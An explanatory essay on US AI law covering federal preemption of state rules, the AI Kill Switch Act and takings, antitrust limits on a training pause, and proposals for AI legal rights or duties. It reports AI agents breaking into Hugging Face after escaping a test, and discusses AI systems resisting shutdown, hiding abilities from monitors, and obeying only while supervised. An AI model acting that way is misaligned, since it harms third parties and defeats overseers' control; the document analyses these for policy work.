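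Two doctrines limit state regulation of AI. The first is preemption, by which federal law displaces state law. The second is the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has not acted. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under a balancing test the Supreme Court set out in 1970, a state also may not burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify.

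A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California law can change what people use in Texas. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to challenge a state law on that ground alone. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states, so producers argued that the ban in effect regulated farms across the country. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and held that large effects in other states don't by themselves make a law unconstitutional. The justices disagreed about the balancing test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but most of them kept it.

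SB 53 would probably survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, because it treats Californian and other developers alike and mainly requires them to publish and report. A state would have a much weaker case if it tried to stop a company elsewhere from training a model that the company never offered in that state. The California pork law that the Supreme Court upheld governed sales in California.

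Opponents of state regulation have therefore turned to Congress. In May 2025, Frazier, another of the agenda's authors, and Adam Thierer argued in Lawfare for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. States were considering about 1,000 AI bills, and Frazier and Thierer feared that conflicting rules would slow innovation and burden small companies most. The House included a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

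The patchwork of state laws is a real problem, but a moratorium without federal safety rules would remove the only rules there are. It could also weaken liability, because tort law is mostly state law and a moratorium might stop state courts and legislatures from adapting it to AI. That would matter most to those who, like Weil, rely heavily on tort law.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to pursue a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, and WLF (2026) concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise in Congress. A March 2026 White House framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Political pressure can stop a state bill without preemption.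 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it; Fiefia then ousted a sitting senator.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. In return, the draft would have created federal duties, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's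 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

States would have kept their general laws, their rules on deployed systems and their existing common-law remedies. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July breach, even though OpenAI was only testing the agents. But a state could not have passed a safety rule specifically for such tests. Someone who spent $200 fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards would also have counted as a developer under the preemption clause, so states could not have specifically regulated that work. Yet the federal duties would have applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

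LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposed passing it in that form. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties, but only on the subjects the bill itself covers, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill is aimed at SB 53 and similar statutes in New York and Illinois. According to Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

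Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to build. This gap looks like the bill's worst flaw, and Congress could fix it by delaying preemption until the audits begin. The preemption clause also has no expiry date.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard.

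### Emergency shutdowns

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Arbel and colleagues ask whether ordering a company to switch off a model that earns billions of dollars a year would be such a taking. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran made the question concrete in July 2026 by introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most expensive systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that power. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A system's interfering with its own shutdown or concealing its abilities from a monitor also counts, even if nobody is hurt. The company would have to preserve the model's weights. It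 could ask the Secretary to reconsider and could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force during reconsideration. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not promise compensation, but a company could still sue for it under the Constitution. If officials took the weights for the government's own use, the company would have a strong claim. A shutdown order lets the company keep the weights but restricts their use, so a court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The test's three factors are the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

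The economic impact depends mostly on how long the order lasts. A week's suspension would cost little compared with a model's total earnings, while a permanent shutdown could destroy the commercial value of a system whose training used over $100 million of computing power. The bill sets no time limit, but under the FRONTIER Act a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the government made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Those limits would help the government in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

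A company that trains a model after the bill becomes law has a weaker claim that a shutdown upset its expectations than the owner of a model trained earlier, because it knew the government might shut the model down. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where a company had given trade secrets to a regulator under a statute that allowed their disclosure. The character of the order favours the government, which would be preventing harm and not acquiring property for itself.

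Under the nuisance exception in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government can ban a use of land without paying compensation, even if the ban wipes out all the land's value, when existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. A court might well extend the exception to an AI system that keeps breaking into other people's computers, because nobody has a right to run one. The exception is harder to apply to a model that concealed an ability from a monitor but injured nobody, because no established rule of nuisance law forbids that. The strongest claim for compensation would therefore come from a company whose older model the government shut down indefinitely after a harmless incident of this sort. In most other cases, the company would probably lose.

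A more immediate weakness is the bill's exception for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Rep. Ted Lieu cited hacking by rogue agents in August as a reason to pass the bill within the year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the exception might cover that break-in. The government could answer that the agents left the test when they escaped, but the bill ought to make that explicit.

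### An agreement to pause

If only one company stops training more powerful models, its competitors may overtake it. An agreement to stop together would avoid this, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If rival AI developers agreed to a pause, they would be agreeing not to make better products for a time, so a court might condemn the agreement without a full inquiry.

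The rule of reason would not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the rule of reason does not let defendants argue that competition itself is harmful. Anyone who wants an exception for a dangerous industry has to ask Congress.

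AI companies would make almost the same argument. The risk to people who never bought their products would not set their case apart, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. Narrower cooperation has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge. Common safety tests, for instance, could promote competition by helping customers compare models. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over an agreement, but private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages.

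Neither the text of the AI Kill Switch Act nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act contains an antitrust exemption for a pause. The nearest provision was in the June draft, which would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share data about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That would have let developers warn one another about an attack but not agree to stop training.

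A government order avoids the problem, because a company that obeys one has not made an agreement with its competitors. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, but only after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be of little use to companies that wanted to pause as a precaution.

Sharma's professional body could also violate antitrust law if it told engineers to stop work. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a state licensing board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A board of practising AI engineers would need that supervision to be immune if it ordered a pause.

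## Giving AI systems legal rights and duties

Tort law and safety regulation apply to the people and companies behind an AI system. Arbel and colleagues also ask whether the law should deal with some systems directly. They ask whether AI agents should be able to make contracts or form corporations, whether certain autonomous systems should be liable themselves, "as corporations are", and how freely agents should trade on financial markets or sell goods and services. They treat these as questions of safety and want to know how the power to make contracts would change the risk from autonomous systems. None of their 64 questions is about whether an AI system can suffer or deserves rights for its own sake.

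### Legal personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name, and it doesn't require a mind or a body. A company is a legal person that can own a factory, sue a supplier and owe damages separately from its shareholders, but it can't vote. A child is also a legal person, although in most US states she can cancel most contracts she makes. Legal persons therefore don't all have the same rights and duties, and a legislature could give an AI system some of them without the rest.

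At present AI systems have none. The law treats them as property, which the owner may copy, change or delete.

### A game of war and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems a few rights would make people safer. Salib co-wrote the agenda, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They focus on systems that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power, meaning that people can't be sure of controlling the system but the system can't be sure of winning a fight.

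A company has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system, because the same chips could run one that serves the company better. The law would back the company. But the system can't achieve its goal once it has been shut down, so it has reason to resist, and to disable anyone likely to take the company's side.

Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a two-player game between humans and AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

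| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If the humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

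Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed might seem more promising. If this right moved 1,500 of the humans' payoff of 5,000 to an AI that obeys them, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and the humans would still have 3,500.

However, this solution is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey. The humans need more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then do better to attack them. Together they need more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every improvement in its position leaves the humans worse off.

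Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights: to make contracts, to own property and to bring tort claims. With these rights, an AI system could sell a vaccine design for computing time. It could sue for breach of contract if the buyer refused to provide the computing time, and property rights would stop others from taking what it had earned. Tort claims would deter people from threatening to destroy it unless it worked for nothing.

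The two sides couldn't make a binding contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small deals. In the model, each deal that both sides honour gives each of them 3, and then they can trade again. Attacking a trading partner still gives the attacker 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, which is more than an attack gives.

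The rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems, because giving up that advantage would show that people's offer to cooperate was sincere.

### What the model needs

The figure of 1,667 deals depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 however much it has already earned, as though the attack wiped out its savings. If the attacker kept its savings, past deals would not matter, and peace would last only while each side expected at least 1,667 *more* deals.

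In the model, a deal in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future deals would generally just increase the number needed for trade to match attacking. That holds only if the discount is small. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so no number of deals can match the 5,000 from attacking. Very frequent trade would reduce this problem, because little time would pass between deals.

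The AI must also value something that it could lose. A system built to find prime numbers needs computing time, so it has a reason to earn money and keep it. A system has much less reason to protect its money if it can finish its task in an afternoon, or if people would not let it pursue its goal at any price.

Courts would also have to know which AI system they were dealing with. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and a court could treat them as 700 debtors or as one. With 700 debtors, an agent that owed damages might hand its money to a copy of itself, while treating them all as one debtor would also take money from copies that had done nothing wrong. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies which share a goal and coordinate may count as a single decision-maker, but they leave the general question open. They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves, since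 an AI population that could grow without limit would upset the balance.

Finally, trade must be worth more to the AI than taking control. People might have something to sell even to a system that was better than them at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work.

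The argument fails if the system is short of energy. People need energy to live, so the system would do better to take it from them than to trade, as Salib and Goldstein accept. They also accept that a system strong enough to win a conflict without risk or losses would have little reason to trade.

They support the general idea with research on human conflict. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Such evidence shows that trade can reduce hostility between groups of people who already live side by side, but we can infer little from it about a trading partner that can copy itself and may soon have no use for anyone's labour.

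### Power and blame

The most obvious danger of these rights is that an AI system could spend its earnings on more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make things worse. A weak system would remain controllable, and an overwhelmingly strong one could defeat humanity with or without rights. A moderately strong one would attack if it had no rights, so at worst rights would postpone the attack. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if the system used it to become overwhelmingly strong.

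To prevent that, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They might also have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain uncontrollable power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

The reply works only if war would otherwise be nearly certain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other game-theoretic models could describe the starting point, including some in which attacking is not always the best choice. If people could have kept a moderately powerful system under control for another ten years, giving it property would have added a danger without preventing a war. The proposed duties would help, but enforcing them means detecting self-improvement that the system has strong reasons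 to hide.

Another objection is that personhood could shield developers from liability. A company might argue that its AI agent was the wrongdoer, leaving the victim to sue an agent that has no money. Salib and Goldstein don't answer this objection, though they say they would welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI.

Giving AI systems legal rights and duties would not necessarily free their developers from liability. An employee is a legal person and can be sued for harm she does at work, but her employer is usually liable as well. Ramakrishnan objects to treating developers as the employers of their AI agents, but a legislature could reach the same result by imposing strict liability on developers. It would have to specify this liability when it granted the rights, since otherwise the companies would certainly dispute it in court.

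### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse to act illegally, even when a user orders it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the case is strongest for agents that work for the state. Fear of prosecution gives human officials a reason to refuse illegal orders, but an agent built only to obey would carry them out.

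A legal problem with the proposal is that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so at present it has no law to break. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it.

The proposed solution is a new status called legal actorship, which would give an AI agent legal duties but not the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax.

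An agent without property can't pay a fine, so its duties would mainly serve as a standard for the people who build, test and use it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach, for example, would have violated a duty not to break into other people's computers even if nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Legislators or courts would still have to decide what legal consequences, if any, OpenAI would face.

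Law-Following AI differs from Salib and Goldstein's plan mainly in how it gets agents to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train agents to comply, whereas Salib and Goldstein want agents to comply because they could otherwise lose money or freedom. Law-Following AI therefore needs alignment to succeed at least well enough that agents obey the law, while Salib and Goldstein are planning for alignment to fail. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can make obedience last, because an agent may behave lawfully during testing and stop once supervision weakens.

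The two approaches are compatible, since an agent trained to obey the law could also have property to lose. Salib, Arbel and Frazier all contributed to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, whose lead author, Kolt, also co-wrote the agenda, surveys the wider field and sets out three research directions. The first is getting AI systems to comply with legal rules. The second is adapting methods of legal interpretation to the way AI systems reason. Judges often have to apply a vague statute to a case its drafters never imagined, and an AI system with vague instructions has much the same task. The third is using legal concepts as models for making AI systems reliable and able to cooperate.

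Kolt and colleagues treat it as an open question which laws a particular system should follow. This is a serious problem for a product sold in many countries, because an agent that obeyed a repressive state's laws would help enforce them.

### A company run by AI

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein's February 2026 article on telling AI agents apart proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. The corporation could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, but the AI systems running it would not become legal persons themselves.

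This would make it easier to deal with copies, because a victim could sue the corporation without proving which copy of an AI system had harmed her, and could be paid from its assets. The corporation would also have human owners whom the authorities could trace. Neither Salib and Goldstein's earlier plan nor legal actorship requires such owners.

Putting an AI agent into a corporation would not remove the worry about shielding developers. If the owners had ordinary limited liability, they could put a dangerous agent into a corporation with almost no money. A legislature could respond by requiring minimum capital or insurance. It might also have to change company law, since Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human.

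### States that have banned AI personhood

Some states have already banned legal personhood for AI systems. Contract, property and tort law are mostly state law, so these bans could block much of what Salib and Goldstein propose. Idaho acted first, in 2022, after a state representative warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that owned themselves, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* count Tennessee as the fourth, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the state's bill as pending on 29 June 2026.

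Idaho Code's *Prohibition of AI Personhood* (2022) provides that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". It preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

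Neither text clearly rules out an algorithmic corporation, because the legal person would be the company. Legal actorship might also remain possible, since it is designed to avoid personhood.

Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further. According to AI Frontiers, they would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. The bar on responsibility would make it difficult to give AI agents legal duties of their own. Declaring AI systems non-sentient does not rebut Salib and Goldstein's argument, which depends only on how systems behave.

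Many supporters of the bans want to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed the state's House 94 to 2 in March 2026, spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". A statute making developers liable would address that problem more directly.

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently, and proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the laws are not permanent, and the Nonhuman Rights Project is already challenging Utah's in court. But repeal takes time, and if Salib and Goldstein are right, people need to grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous.
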